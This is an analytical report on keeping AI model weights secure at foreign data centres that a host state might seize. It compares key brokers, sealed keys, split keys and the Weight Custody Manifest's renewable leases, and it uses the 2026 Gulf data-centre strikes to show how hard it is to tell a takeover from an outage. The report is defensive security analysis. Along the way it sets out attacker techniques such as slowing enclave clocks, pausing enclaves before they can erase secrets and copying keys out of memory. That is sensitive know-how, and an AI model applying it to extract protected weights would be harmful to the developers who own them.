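Confidential virtual machines have no such counter of their own, according to Sommer and colleagues. AMD's firmware can block a return to an earlier version of itself, but that does not protect a file on the virtual machine's disk. Sommer and colleagues also reject borrowed SGX counters, which take 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wear out within days. Those limits are a problem for a busy storage system, but they would hardly affect a permission that changes once per restart, or about every 100 days on each server here.

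The harder problem is where to put the counter. Sommer and colleagues place it with a trusted outside party, so each update requires a network round trip. If that party is in the developer's country, the sealed key needs the link at every restart, and the developer loses the advantage of sealing. If the counter is in the building, the host can attack it. Chu and colleagues instead copy disk writes to other machines, but at least one of those machines must still have the latest data after an attack. A host that controls the whole building can switch them all off and restore every disk to an earlier state.

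### The three placements in the hypothetical facility

The table below assumes that there are no leases and that each server restarts about once every 100 days. The local broker stores the model key in the building and can verify attestations offline. The sealed keys have no counter outside the host's reach.

| Placement | Service after the host cuts the links | What the seizer physically holds | When the developer's refusal takes effect |
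| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote broker at each boot | 74 servers after 30 days, 37 after 100 days | The encrypted weights, and running enclaves with the key and readable weights in memory | At each server's next restart, on average 100 days away |
| Local broker | All 100 servers, until the key store fails or its verification data expires | The encrypted weights, the running enclaves, and the store with the key and its policy | At the next restart if the links are up and the developer can still control the store; never if they are cut |
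| Sealed key | All 100 servers, each until its processor fails or its software changes | The encrypted weights, the running enclaves, 100 sealed copies of the key, and the chips that open them | Never, even with the links up, because a restart needs no permission |

The difference is greatest if the host switches the machines off. With a remote broker, once a server has lost power, the host cannot use it as an inference oracle until the developer releases the key again. With sealed keys, the host can move the servers elsewhere and have the model running the same day. With a local broker, it must move the key store as well.

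A local broker or sealed keys also make physical attacks easier to repeat. If an attempt to read a server's memory crashes it, a remote broker can block the restart, so the host has at most 100 crashes to learn from. With either local option, the host can restart the same server and try again until the hardware breaks. That is a large added risk for keeping about three servers running during a three-day cable fault, although a site with frequent power cuts would benefit more.

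*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rents machines from anonymous, untrusted providers and keeps the key broker elsewhere. The system releases a disk key at each boot, only after attestation, and ties each virtual machine to the network address from which it first attested. If that address changes for any reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the provider has to request a new one. A seized data centre could keep its address if its network links stayed intact, so the rule would mostly hinder a host that moved the machines.

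Microsoft accepts that disconnected sites "cannot rely on live cloud detection, policy updates, or revocation" and tells them to verify and enforce locally. It also recommends key leases that lapse when a machine's new evidence no longer matches what the verifier approved. These leases are a sensible protection against an intruder who tampers with a customer's machines, but after a seizure the evidence still matches and the host controls the local verifier. Microsoft relies on physical controls for whatever measurement cannot detect, and the host also controls these at a seized site.

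### Splitting the key between the building and elsewhere

As a middle option, the developer could split the key into two shares, keeping one in a local store at the facility and the other in its home country. The simplest method generates a random number as long as the key and combines the two with XOR, an operation that compares them bit by bit. The random number is one share and the result is the other. Either share alone looks like noise, but XORing them together recovers the key.

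*EigenAI* (2026) uses a more flexible version for an application's private key. It splits the key into *n* shares, any *t* of which can rebuild it, and distributes them across a network of key servers. Each server releases its share only to an enclave that passes attestation. The paper suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. With *t* = 2 and a key of 7, for example, the scheme uses a line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 5, at each step. The shares are the next three points on the line, 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them determine the line and therefore the key. The first share alone, 12, fits a key of 7 with steps of 5, but also a key of 3 with steps of 9. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

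Splitting the key protects well against theft from one place. A burglar who opens the local store gets a share that is useless by itself, and so does an intruder in the developer's key service. But splitting does not help servers restart when the links are cut. If the building has enough shares to restart a server on its own, a host that seizes the building has enough too.

Splitting the key across several remote holders can at least allow for an outage at one of them. Suppose the facility, the developer and a partner in a third country each hold one share, and any two shares can rebuild the key. A server can then restart when either the developer's service or the partner's is down. After a seizure, however, the host has the facility's share and needs only one more, so the developer and the partner must both refuse to release theirs. Requiring all three shares would let either remote holder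 block a restart, but an outage at either would also block it.

The developer could also let a broker enclave in the building keep the remote share in memory for, say, three days at a time. Servers could then restart during a brief cable fault, but the host would lose the ability to restart them if the developer stopped renewing the permission.

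## The Weight Custody Manifest and permission that must be renewed

A key lease also works on servers that are already running, because the enclave's own software shuts down the model when the lease lapses. The developer does not have to wait for a restart or ask the host to stop the model. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published in September 2026, includes such a lease in its rules.

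*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) attributes demand for the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) to customers asking AI labs to hand over valuable models to run on infrastructure the customers control, including sovereign clouds that stay within one country's legal borders. Once the weights are there, the lab has only its contract to rely on. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, states the aim: "WCM protects the model from the customer".

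WCM is still a developer preview. In October 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bought OPAQUE, the company behind it. *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) described Anthropic as taking on the team while OPAQUE winds down. In either case, the people who wrote the specification now work for a developer with its own weights to protect.

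### A policy with two signatures

The manifest is a file that goes with the encrypted weights. Siddique describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. It identifies the weights and contains the release policy, which lists the measurements of approved serving software and the evidence a machine must supply. Two parties sign it. The "builder" is the company that made the model, here the developer, and the "custodian" runs the key broker.

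Because the manifest needs two signatures, neither party can loosen the rules alone. A host that wanted to approve a program for copying weights to disk would need the developer to sign a manifest containing that program's measurement. This is an improvement on a list of reference values that the host helps to maintain.

It helps much less if the host is the custodian, because whoever runs the broker can bypass its rules. For a data centre abroad, the custodian should be the developer itself or a company beyond the host state's reach.

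The second signature could also slow the developer down. To withdraw approval from a flawed program, the developer needs a stricter manifest, which an unfriendly custodian could refuse to sign. The developer should therefore insist on being able to halt renewals by itself, without a new manifest.

Old manifests are also a problem because their signatures remain valid. A host could present last year's manifest, which approves software since found to have a vulnerability. In Siddique's example, the broker prevents this by pinning, which means it stores the identity of the one manifest it accepts. The broker gives nothing to a machine that presents a different manifest, even if that manifest's signatures are valid.

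### From the challenge to the key

The key release resembles NVIDIA's. The broker issues a single-use nonce as a challenge. The enclave returns signed evidence that covers the nonce, the enclave's measurement and a public key it has just created, and the GPU adds its own evidence if the policy requires it. If all the evidence matches the manifest, the broker encrypts the model key with that public key, much as the deposit service does in C8s.

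OPAQUE calls this encryption sealing. The private key that decrypts the message exists only in the enclave's memory, so the message can't be decrypted after a restart, unlike a sealed key on disk.

The key is sealed because the host carries the messages. A host could present a genuine enclave's evidence as another machine's, but that machine could not read the key sent back. Tying evidence to the right machine is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and with all seven, an attacker could get a client to verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one. WCM encrypts the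 key itself to a public key inside the signed evidence, so it should depend less on the connection, but OPAQUE's public example does not run that step.

The developer would want every lease renewal to repeat steps 1 to 4, because fresh evidence lets the broker apply today's rules to a machine that started last month. If the developer withdraws a flawed program's measurement, every enclave running that program fails its next renewal, whereas under NVIDIA's design those enclaves could keep running until they restarted.

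Repeated attestation adds limited protection because each measurement covers only the enclave's launch. An enclave that an attacker broke into after launch can still pass.

### OPAQUE's tests

OPAQUE supplies a public example, a Python software kit, and a suite of 91 test cases. In the example, a broker releases the key for a request with an approved measurement and refuses a request with a changed measurement because it is not on the accepted list. The example uses no weights or enclave. As Pogorelec points out, the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, the attestation evidence is synthetic, and the key is a placeholder.

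All 91 test cases pass. They are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases, and cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. If the levels follow that order, only 12 cases concern what happens after an enclave has the key. The suite checks processor evidence against made-up root certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls it a self-test, not an independent certification. It can catch a broker that misapplies the policy, but it does not test whether secrets can be extracted from a given chip.

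OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence because real chips signed the attestation reports. But the exchange Pogorelec describes ends when the key is delivered, so it supports the claim that release works on current hardware but doesn't show whether an enclave on that hardware stops and erases its key on time. The cloud companies also presumably weren't trying to interfere.

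A smaller result is that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Developers need repeatable builds to know what measurement to expect.

### How long a lease lets a seized enclave run

The Agentic AI Foundation's most important rule here is that an enclave must renew its authorisation "within the configured cadence" or stop serving and wipe the key. The specification leaves the timing to the parties, so the developer has to choose it.

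Let *L* be the length of a lease and *R* the time between renewals, with each renewal resetting the lease to its full length. When renewals stop, the last successful one happened somewhere between 0 and *R* ago. That gives:

time left = L − time since last renewal

L − R ≤ time left ≤ L

The same range applies whether the developer has refused to renew or a cut cable has prevented renewal. A revoked enclave can therefore keep serving for at most *L* after revocation. An enclave keeps serving through any outage shorter than *L* − *R* and stops during any outage longer than *L*. For outages between those lengths, whether it stops depends on when it last renewed.

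With a 24-hour lease and hourly renewal, a revoked enclave can keep running for up to 24 hours, and service is certain to survive a 23-hour outage. If the hypothetical facility spreads its renewals evenly, all 100 servers keep working for 23 hours after the host cuts the links. Then one shuts down about every 36 seconds until all are down. Without leases, 37 would still be running after 100 days.

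With a one-hour lease and renewal every five minutes, servers can run for at most 60 minutes after revocation, and service is sure to survive an outage of up to 55 minutes. The servers go down three seconds apart during the last five minutes. The facility now sends 28,800 renewals a day instead of 2,400, but at the 188 milliseconds that Sommer and colleagues measured for an attestation, each server would spend less than a minute a day on them.

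The main drawback of short leases is lower reliability. With one-hour leases, a 70-minute cable fault stops all 100 servers, and each must then attest again and reload its weights. The same fault has no effect on a facility with 24-hour leases. Short leases also make the broker a more tempting target, because anyone who can keep it offline for an hour can shut down the facility. A fault at NVIDIA can also shut it down if the broker relies on NVIDIA's online service to check GPU evidence at each renewal.

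These figures assume that an enclave retries a failed renewal every few seconds. If it waited for its next hourly slot instead, it could still be waiting when the link came back, and the longest outage that a 24-hour lease is sure to survive would drop from 23 hours to 22. Setting *L* equal to *R* would be even worse, because the enclave would renew only as its lease ran out, and a fault lasting a few seconds could stop it.

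If the enclave can keep running for a grace period *G* after its lease expires, both figures rise by *G*. A revoked enclave can then serve for up to *L* + *G*, and service is sure to survive an outage shorter than *L* − *R* + *G*.

| Lease and renewal interval | Grace period | Longest service after revocation | Outage that service is sure to survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours, renewed hourly | None | 24 hours | 23 hours |
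| 24 hours, renewed hourly | 6 hours | 30 hours | 29 hours |
| 1 hour, renewed every 5 minutes | None | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 1 hour, renewed every 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 85 minutes |

A grace period of this kind only lengthens the lease. A more useful version would have the enclave stop answering queries when the lease expires but keep the key until the grace period ends. Service would resume at once if the link came back in time, and a seizer would get no extra answers. However, the key and the weights would stay in memory longer, giving a seizer who can attack the hardware more time to try to extract them. As Siddique describes it, WCM requires the enclave to wipe the key as soon as authorisation lapses.

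When the links are up, the developer can stop the enclave sooner than *L*. If the broker answers a renewal request with a signed refusal, and the software treats that as an order to stop, the enclave stops within *R*. The host can discard the refusal, so *L* remains the guaranteed limit. *L* is also counted only from when the developer stops renewing the lease. If the host leaves the links up and the developer takes six hours to learn of the seizure, a 24-hour lease allows up to 30 hours of use.

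Shortening *R* brings the two columns of figures closer together, with little drawback. It cannot make the survivable outage longer than the time a seizer gets, because an enclave that receives nothing from the broker cannot distinguish an outage from a seizure. Choosing *L* therefore means deciding how long a loss of contact should last before the developer treats it as a seizure.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies a similar rule to AI agents that start other agents. Each agent's credentials depend on regular heartbeat signals from its parent. If the signals stop, the credentials become unusable within a fixed time, and the services that check them need only a stored public key and a local clock. Deochake's limit adds two terms to the basic window. A developer calculating a lease should likewise leave room for clock error and for an answer that is unfinished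 when the lease expires.

### A clock the host cannot slow

These calculations all depend on the enclave's clock, and the enclave is in the host's building. An ordinary virtual machine gets the time from the hypervisor or a network server, and a hostile host can falsify both. Processors also have a time-stamp counter that rises at a steady rate, but a hypervisor can normally shift or rescale it for each virtual machine. If the host slowed the counter to a tenth of its proper speed, a 24-hour lease would last ten days.

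AMD and Intel both offer a counter that the hypervisor cannot adjust in this way. AMD's is called Secure TSC. AMD's security processor helps to fix the counter's rate and starting point when the virtual machine launches, and the hypervisor cannot change them afterwards. In TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, Intel-signed software called the TDX module does much the same job. Since Secure TSC is optional, the developer's program should check that it is on and request the key only if it is.

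Neither counter gives the date, but the enclave only has to measure the time since its last lease renewal. It can keep the deadline in memory, because a restart erases both the key and the deadline, and the enclave must then go back to the broker. If the key were sealed on disk, the host could avoid the deadline by restarting the server, recovering the key and beginning with a fresh counter.

The enclave should count the lease from the moment it sent the renewal request, not from the moment the reply arrived. Otherwise the host could extend the lease by delaying the reply. Suppose the broker approves a renewal and the host holds the message until the old lease has nearly run out, almost 24 hours later. An enclave that counted from arrival would then run for another 24 hours, so the limit after revocation would be close to 48 hours. Counting from the request prevents this because the enclave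 always sends the request before the broker approves it.

A host that holds the hardware could also have a skilled engineer try to slow the oscillator on the circuit board, on which the counter ultimately depends. Reducing its frequency by 10% would stretch 24 hours to 26 hours and 40 minutes. A much larger reduction would probably crash the machine, and the engineer would have to work with the power on because a restart loses the key. The broker can compare the enclave's counter with its own clock at every renewal, but it would detect the slowdown only if the host began it before cutting the links.

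The developer could also limit the amount of work done under each lease. If a server normally gives 100,000 answers a day, each renewal might allow 150,000, and the enclave would stop when it reached that number or when time ran out. A host that slowed the clock tenfold would still get only 150,000 answers. The allowance has to cover the busiest ordinary day, so the limit would not keep a seizer much below normal use.

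NVIDIA's first full release of the H100's confidential mode had an accidental limit on use. The release notes (NVIDIA, 2024) warn that the encryption between processor and GPU is safe only up to a certain amount of use, after which the virtual machine needs to restart. The software could not replace the session key while running, and each transfer used up one of a finite supply of numbers that must never repeat under the same key. Once the supply ran out, transfers failed. A restart would send the enclave back to the broker, so in principle this limit would also end a seized session. It would be a poor substitute for a lease, though, because the weights cross to the GPU only once, and after that the traffic is mostly questions and answers, which take up far less space. A host could make the supply last by asking fewer questions, and NVIDIA has good reason to remove the limit for its paying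 customers.

### What an enclave has to erase

When the lease expires, the software has to destroy both the key, which is a few dozen bytes in the processor's memory, and the decrypted weights, which fill hundreds of gigabytes, mostly in the GPUs. Wiping the key alone would leave a complete model in GPU memory, so the developer's program should go beyond the rule as Siddique states it and also overwrite the weights, or reset the GPUs so that they clear their own memory. An H100 can write roughly three terabytes a second to its memory, so clearing 80 gigabytes takes a small fraction of a second.

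The key is the trickier of the two. Siddique warns that a state change in a Python program does not by itself prove that a production system has erased its memory. A program can mark a lease as lapsed, and even delete the variable that held the key, while the bytes stay in memory until something overwrites them. Python also makes copies that the programmer never sees. Programs in lower-level languages can overwrite a chosen part of memory, but compilers sometimes remove that step because nothing later in the program reads the result. The operating system and the library that decrypts the weights may also have their own copies of the key.

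A developer could test this before installing anything by running the real serving software on its own machine with confidential mode off, letting the lease expire, then dumping the memory and searching it for the key and samples of the weights. This would find copies that the software leaves in memory, but not any that exist only when confidential mode is on. OPAQUE's published cases do not include a test of this kind on real hardware.

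### Pausing the enclave before it can erase anything

Even a perfect erasing routine works only if it runs, and the hypervisor decides when a virtual machine gets processor time. Asad and colleagues list pausing, resuming, copying and moving a virtual machine among the things a hostile hypervisor can do on AMD's chips. A host can therefore freeze an enclave one minute before its lease expires and leave it frozen.

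The frozen enclave cannot answer questions, but the protected counter keeps rising. If the host resumes the enclave a month later, the program detects that its lease has expired and erases everything. The host gains at most whatever the program was about to do when the pause began, which is one piece of an answer if the program checks the counter before producing each piece. With an ordinary clock that stopped during the pause, the host could use the lease an hour at a time over 24 days.

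Pausing does, however, prevent the erasure. While the machines have power, the key stays in encrypted memory and the weights stay in GPU memory, which is not encrypted on an H100. The 24-hour limit on service does not limit how long a host can keep the secrets there while its engineers work out how to reach them.

A host can also try to freeze only part of the enclave. A large virtual machine has many virtual processors, and the hypervisor schedules each of them. If the developer's program runs the lease timer on one processor and answers questions on the others, the host could stop the timer's processor and let the rest continue. Asad and colleagues note that the hypervisor also controls when timer interrupts arrive, so the host could instead hold back these signals, which tell a program that a set time has passed. The code that produces the answers should therefore check the lease itself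 rather than rely on a separate timer. If it reads the counter and refuses to go on once the deadline has passed, the host cannot stop the check without also stopping the answers.

A host that attacks only through software also cannot evade the deadline by copying the enclave's memory and restoring it later, because AMD's hardware detects replayed memory.

Closing the gap that pausing leaves would require hardware, rather than software, to enforce the deadline. If AMD's security processor could destroy a virtual machine's memory key at a deadline set by the developer, a paused enclave's memory would become unreadable at that time. The GPU would need its own timer to clear the weights. Only the chip makers could add these two features.

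### A copied key has no deadline

A lease relies on a particular program to stop when the lease expires, and it covers only the copies of the key and weights that this program controls.

In Deochake's system, an expired credential is useless to a thief because other services check its date and refuse it. Nothing makes that check on a decryption key, so the right key will decrypt the weights on the host's disks as easily in ten years as it does today. If an attacker copies the key out of an enclave five minutes after a renewal, the copy will still work after the lease ends.

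An attacker could get such a copy in several ways. The serving software might have a bug that lets a specially written question run code inside the enclave, where the attacker could read the key or switch off the deadline. An approved program might include a function for exporting weights, which Siddique warns would still work after attestation. Someone with a stolen platform key could forge evidence for an enclave that does not exist, and the broker would then send the weight key to software that never had a deadline. Expiry of the lease also cannot recover answers that a seizer has already collected.

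The renewals do not reveal a theft. After an attacker copies the weights to another machine, the original enclave can keep attesting every hour with the same measurement and valid signatures, so the broker's log for that day would show the usual 2,400 renewals.

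## Gulf data centres at war and how to tell a takeover from an outage

A key lease treats every long loss of contact as a seizure. During the 2026 war with Iran, several Gulf data centres lost contact with their customers, some permanently. Drones damaged the buildings and local crews put out the fires, but neither the operator nor the news agencies reported that a host government or anyone else had taken control of the machines. The outages show how little a distant customer can learn about a data centre after losing contact with it, even when nobody inside is trying to deceive anyone.

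### The strikes of 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres that should keep working when another zone fails, and the UAE region had three zones. At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of these zones and started a fire, according to AWS's public status log (AWS, 2026). The fire department cut the power to the building and its generators, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

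The next morning, AWS posted notices three minutes apart about new trouble in Bahrain and the UAE. A second UAE zone had lost power, and so had one in Bahrain, where a drone had struck close to a data centre. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Fortune (2026) that Amazon generally sets up its services so that losing a single data centre hardly matters, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity. The UAE lost most of two zones. AWS's main storage service there kept working after the first zone went down but began to fail after the second. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' standard recovery plans relied on the zones as backups for one another.

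The situation in Bahrain worsened in April. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, cited a Financial Times report that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations there at the start of the month. AWS later confirmed that it lost a second Bahraini zone that month, which took down the whole region. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in the worst-hit UAE zone. Most customers had moved by then. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March attacks, citing Amazon's support for the American military. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed both regions as disrupted.

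### What customers could see

AWS posted its first notice about 20 minutes after the first strike and mentioned only "issues". In its next notices, it blamed a "localized power issue". Customers waited five hours to read about the objects and the fire, and about 35 hours to read the word "drone". Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) treated that disclosure itself as news. When 404 Media asked whether an Iranian attack had caused the outage, Amazon did not confirm it and pointed to the status page.

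On 3 March AWS moved its updates to private messages for affected customers, and the public log had no new entry for either region until 30 April. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) noted that the log did not list a second Bahrain disruption in March as a new event, although Reuters had reported it. After the April strike, Bahrain's interior ministry announced a fire at an unnamed company's facility, and Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on the status page.

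Outside outage trackers were no better. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) marked the Bahrain outage as resolved on 21 April, nine days before AWS declared the region unavailable. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) classified the UAE outage as "Minor".

One customer listed connection errors in a forum post titled *AWS Bahrain (me-south-1) connectivity issue* and asked whether there was an outage. The customer's database ran on a service from MongoDB, which rents machines from AWS. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* reported that nobody could run, change, move or restore workloads in Bahrain. A developer with enclaves there would have been in the same position. Its broker's log would show when each server last renewed, but not whether the server had since burned, lost power in a locked room, or been taken to an engineer's bench.

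AWS also listed its key management service and hardware key vaults as disrupted in both regions. A developer that kept its key broker in the local cloud might well have lost the broker along with the servers.

A peacetime outage in AWS's Tokyo region on 11 November 2026 lasted 5 hours and 45 minutes, and AWS first announced it publicly after 54 minutes. New machines failed to start or could not be reached, but machines already running kept working. For part of the outage, AWS's health readings were late or missing, and it told customers to rely on their own. An enclave already running in Tokyo would have kept renewing its lease even while AWS's readings were missing. If the fault had cut the enclave off completely, a 24-hour lease would have outlasted the outage, but a one-hour lease would have expired.

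### The UAE spreads out its campus

Emirati officials began to rethink the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus soon after the attacks started. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, sources said they expect a network of data centres across the country to replace the single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are considering building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The sources also mentioned drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase, which includes OpenAI's cluster, should go ahead as planned with some added protection. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video threatening that cluster, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

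G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it reviews the details continuously. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan.

Dispersal should limit how much one strike can destroy, and a rogue commander could seize only one site at a time. It helps less against the state itself, which can send police to ten buildings as easily as to one. The developer would also have more buildings to watch, each with its own staff and network links. Some of the defences might make a takeover harder to recognise. Jamming equipment could interfere with the developer's backup satellite link, and soldiers at the gate would no longer be unusual if air-defence crews worked at the site every day.

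### Signals from the machines and the building

A missed heartbeat is the easiest signal to collect and the least specific. The host can cause one by cutting a cable, but so can a drone, a ship's anchor or a hacker who floods the broker with traffic. The broker may also have failed, which the developer can check by seeing whether heartbeats from its servers in other countries have stopped too. Heartbeats can also continue after a seizure. They are hard to fake without a genuine chip running the approved software, but the host now has such chips and can leave them connected.

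**Independent links**, such as two fibre routes from different carriers and a satellite terminal, give the developer a little more evidence for telling a takeover from an outage. If one fibre route fails, the cause is probably accidental cable damage. If all three links fail within a minute, the cause is probably at the site, or someone has disabled all three. The host state can order the carriers it licenses to cut the fibres, and it can jam the satellite. But a military strike can have the same effect, and AWS listed private lines, encrypted tunnels and ordinary internet access as disrupted in both Gulf regions. It would help to know whether other customers in the same building are still online, because a fire would probably have cut them off too.

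**Power and cooling readings** come from the host's building-management system, so the host can send last week's figures in place of today's. GPUs also measure their own temperature, and software in the enclave could add that reading to each heartbeat. The host would then have to keep conditions in the room normal, which is easy if it leaves the servers where they are.

**Unexpected restarts** are harder to hide from a remote broker, because each restarted server has to request the key. In the hypothetical facility of 100 servers, about one server restarts each day. If the restarts were independent, ten or more would happen in one day about once every 25,000 years. The developer could therefore be sure that such a cluster had a common cause, but could not tell whether it was a seizure or a dip in the power supply. A careful host would keep the servers running, or restart them one at a time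 to keep the log looking ordinary. An outsider able to disturb the local grid could cause a false alarm.

Chassis sensors record when somebody opens a server's case. They normally report through the server's management controller, which the host administers, so the host could suppress their reports. The developer could instead install a sensor that signs reports with its own key. An intruder would then have to defeat the sensor physically or cut its power, but the developer would struggle to tell a disabled sensor from a faulty one. Technicians also open cases for repairs, so the developer has to check each alarm against an agreed maintenance schedule, but a coerced technician could still tamper with the server during a scheduled visit.

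The developer's own cameras still depend on the host's power and network. The host can unplug them, cover them or put a screen showing old footage in front of the lens. A digital signature shows which camera took a picture, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real. The developer can ask a guard to hold up a card with a random number, much as a broker sends a nonce to a chip. This check exposes old footage, but it doesn't help if the guard is following the host's orders.

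### Signals from people

A duress code is a word or password that looks ordinary to a captor but warns the developer that the person using it is under threat. The host can suppress it by learning the code in advance or by frightening employees so badly that they do not use it. Employees can also trigger it by mistake or out of spite. Local staff with families in the country have good reason to keep quiet, so the developer should not build a system that depends on them using the code. If the developer cuts off the keys a minute after someone enters the code, the host will know whom to blame. A random delay of a few hours would protect the employee but give the host that much longer to use the model.

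Regular calls to staff in different places can also help. If the host detains one of them, it must either explain the missed call or force that person to answer and sound normal.

The earliest warning may be diplomatic, perhaps from an embassy, an intelligence service or the collapse of talks over chips. Brookings points out that host states could use their hold on American infrastructure as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, which would probably be visible for weeks. However, the host can conceal its plans, and the developer's own government may withhold what it knows or exaggerate it to pressure the host. A rival state could also plant a rumour to provoke a shutdown.

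Warnings of an attack by a third country need different treatment. Pattanaik reported that the Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies a day before the April strike. A developer that heard the threat would have had good reason to expect an outage soon, and so to treat one as weaker evidence of a takeover.

### Why attestation keeps passing

Suppose soldiers seize the hypothetical facility at noon and leave everything running. At 12:20, one enclave must renew its lease. Its new attestation report shows the same measurement, firmware version and chip identity as its 11:20 report, so the broker renews the lease.

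The attestation report is still accurate after a takeover, because the software has not changed. The takeover changes only who gives orders in the building, which the chip cannot measure. A proof of location would not help either, since the server has not moved.

A valid heartbeat is therefore almost no evidence that the data centre has not been seized, because it would arrive as reliably after a careful takeover as on an ordinary day. A takeover would cause a missed heartbeat only if the host were careless or wanted to cut the developer off.

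### An illustration with invented numbers

To judge a signal, the developer needs to know how often it occurs for innocent reasons and how often takeovers happen. Let *T* be the number of takeovers per year, *s* the share of takeovers that produce the signal, and *F* the number of innocent occurrences per year. Then:

chance that a signal means a takeover = *T* × *s* / (*T* × *s* + *F*)

Suppose innocent causes produce 12 hour-long silences a year, takeovers happen once in 500 years, and every takeover causes such a silence. The chance that a given silence comes from a takeover is then 0.002 / 12.002, or about one in 6,000.

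Suppose the developer instead looks for every heartbeat stopping on both fibre links while other customers in the building stay online. If this happens once in ten years without a takeover, and every takeover again produces it, the chance that the pattern indicates a takeover rises to 0.002 / 0.102, or about 2%. The table also covers a much rarer pattern and a more dangerous host.

| Signal | Innocent occurrences | Chance of takeover, if takeovers happen once in 500 years | Chance of takeover, if once in 50 years |
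| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour of silence | 12 a year | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Combined pattern | Once in 10 years | 2% | 17% |
| Combined pattern and a duress code | Once in 1,000 years | 67% | 95% |

A signal makes a takeover more likely than not only if takeovers produce it more often than innocent causes do. Nobody has records long enough to show that innocent causes produce a pattern only once in 1,000 years, so the last row depends on a judgement of how often staff send false duress codes.

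The March strikes show that one fire can take out both links at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates understates the risk of losing both. For example, if each link were down for 12 separate hours a year, chosen independently, both would be down in the same hour only about once in 60 years.

The assumption that every takeover produces the combined pattern is also optimistic. If only one in ten did, there would be only a 0.2% chance of a takeover when the pattern appeared, and the developer would miss nine takeovers in ten.

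War does not necessarily make silence more suspicious. If it makes both takeovers and innocent occurrences of the combined pattern ten times as common, the chance that the pattern indicates a takeover stays at 2%. In the Gulf in 2026, outages clearly became much more common, but there is no comparable evidence about seizures.

### Stopping automatically or waiting for a person

An enclave that stopped after one hour of silence would shut down 12 times a year for innocent reasons. If a takeover happens once in 500 years, that is about 6,000 false alarms for each real takeover. Acting on the combined pattern instead would cut this to 50, but only the developer can detect that pattern, not an enclave that has been cut off.

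When the link to an enclave is down, the developer can neither order it to stop nor give it permission to continue. Even if the developer's staff established within ten minutes that an ordinary cable fault had caused the loss of contact, the enclaves would still shut down when their leases ran out. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand how enclaves will behave when cut off, mainly by setting the length of the lease.

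When the links are up, waiting for a person makes more sense. Somebody can telephone the site, ask the embassy and check whether a technician had an appointment to open that server. This takes time, and the decision-makers may have poor information. Anyone relying on AWS's public statements after the first strike would have waited five hours to learn of the fire. Decision-makers may also hesitate for commercial reasons, because a mistaken cut-off will anger customers the same day, while a missed takeover might never be discovered. A deadline would help. The broker would stop renewals if nobody with authority approved further ones within, say, six hours of a serious alarm.

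Combining automatic expiry with human decisions therefore seems better than using either alone. Leases should lapse automatically when contact is lost, and people should decide how to respond to alarms that arrive over a working link. Before an expected air attack, staff might extend the leases to three days so that local services survive a long blackout. If relations with the host are deteriorating, they should shorten them. In a war, staff may face both situations at once, and no lease length suits both.

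A false shutdown harms customers most in wartime. A hospital or an emergency service may lose its foreign connections and then, a day later, lose a model running on undamaged machines in its own city. AWS advised its Gulf customers to move to other regions, and most did, but moving only helps customers who can still reach those regions and may lawfully send their data there. For emergencies, the developer could leave a smaller model in the building that runs without a lease, since its theft would matter much less.

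The host government also objects that if its ministries come to depend on the model, a foreign company can turn off part of its public administration by doing nothing, and that company's own government may be able to order it to. In Computer Weekly's *How geopolitical instability could reshape Gulf datacentre investments and sovereign AI strategies*, Mehdi Paryavi of the International Data Center Authority said governments would respond to instability by trying to become more independent and build sovereign computing. A heartbeat requirement would surely strengthen that wish. It could also let the host's enemies shut down the model by cutting the links, without having to hit the data centre.

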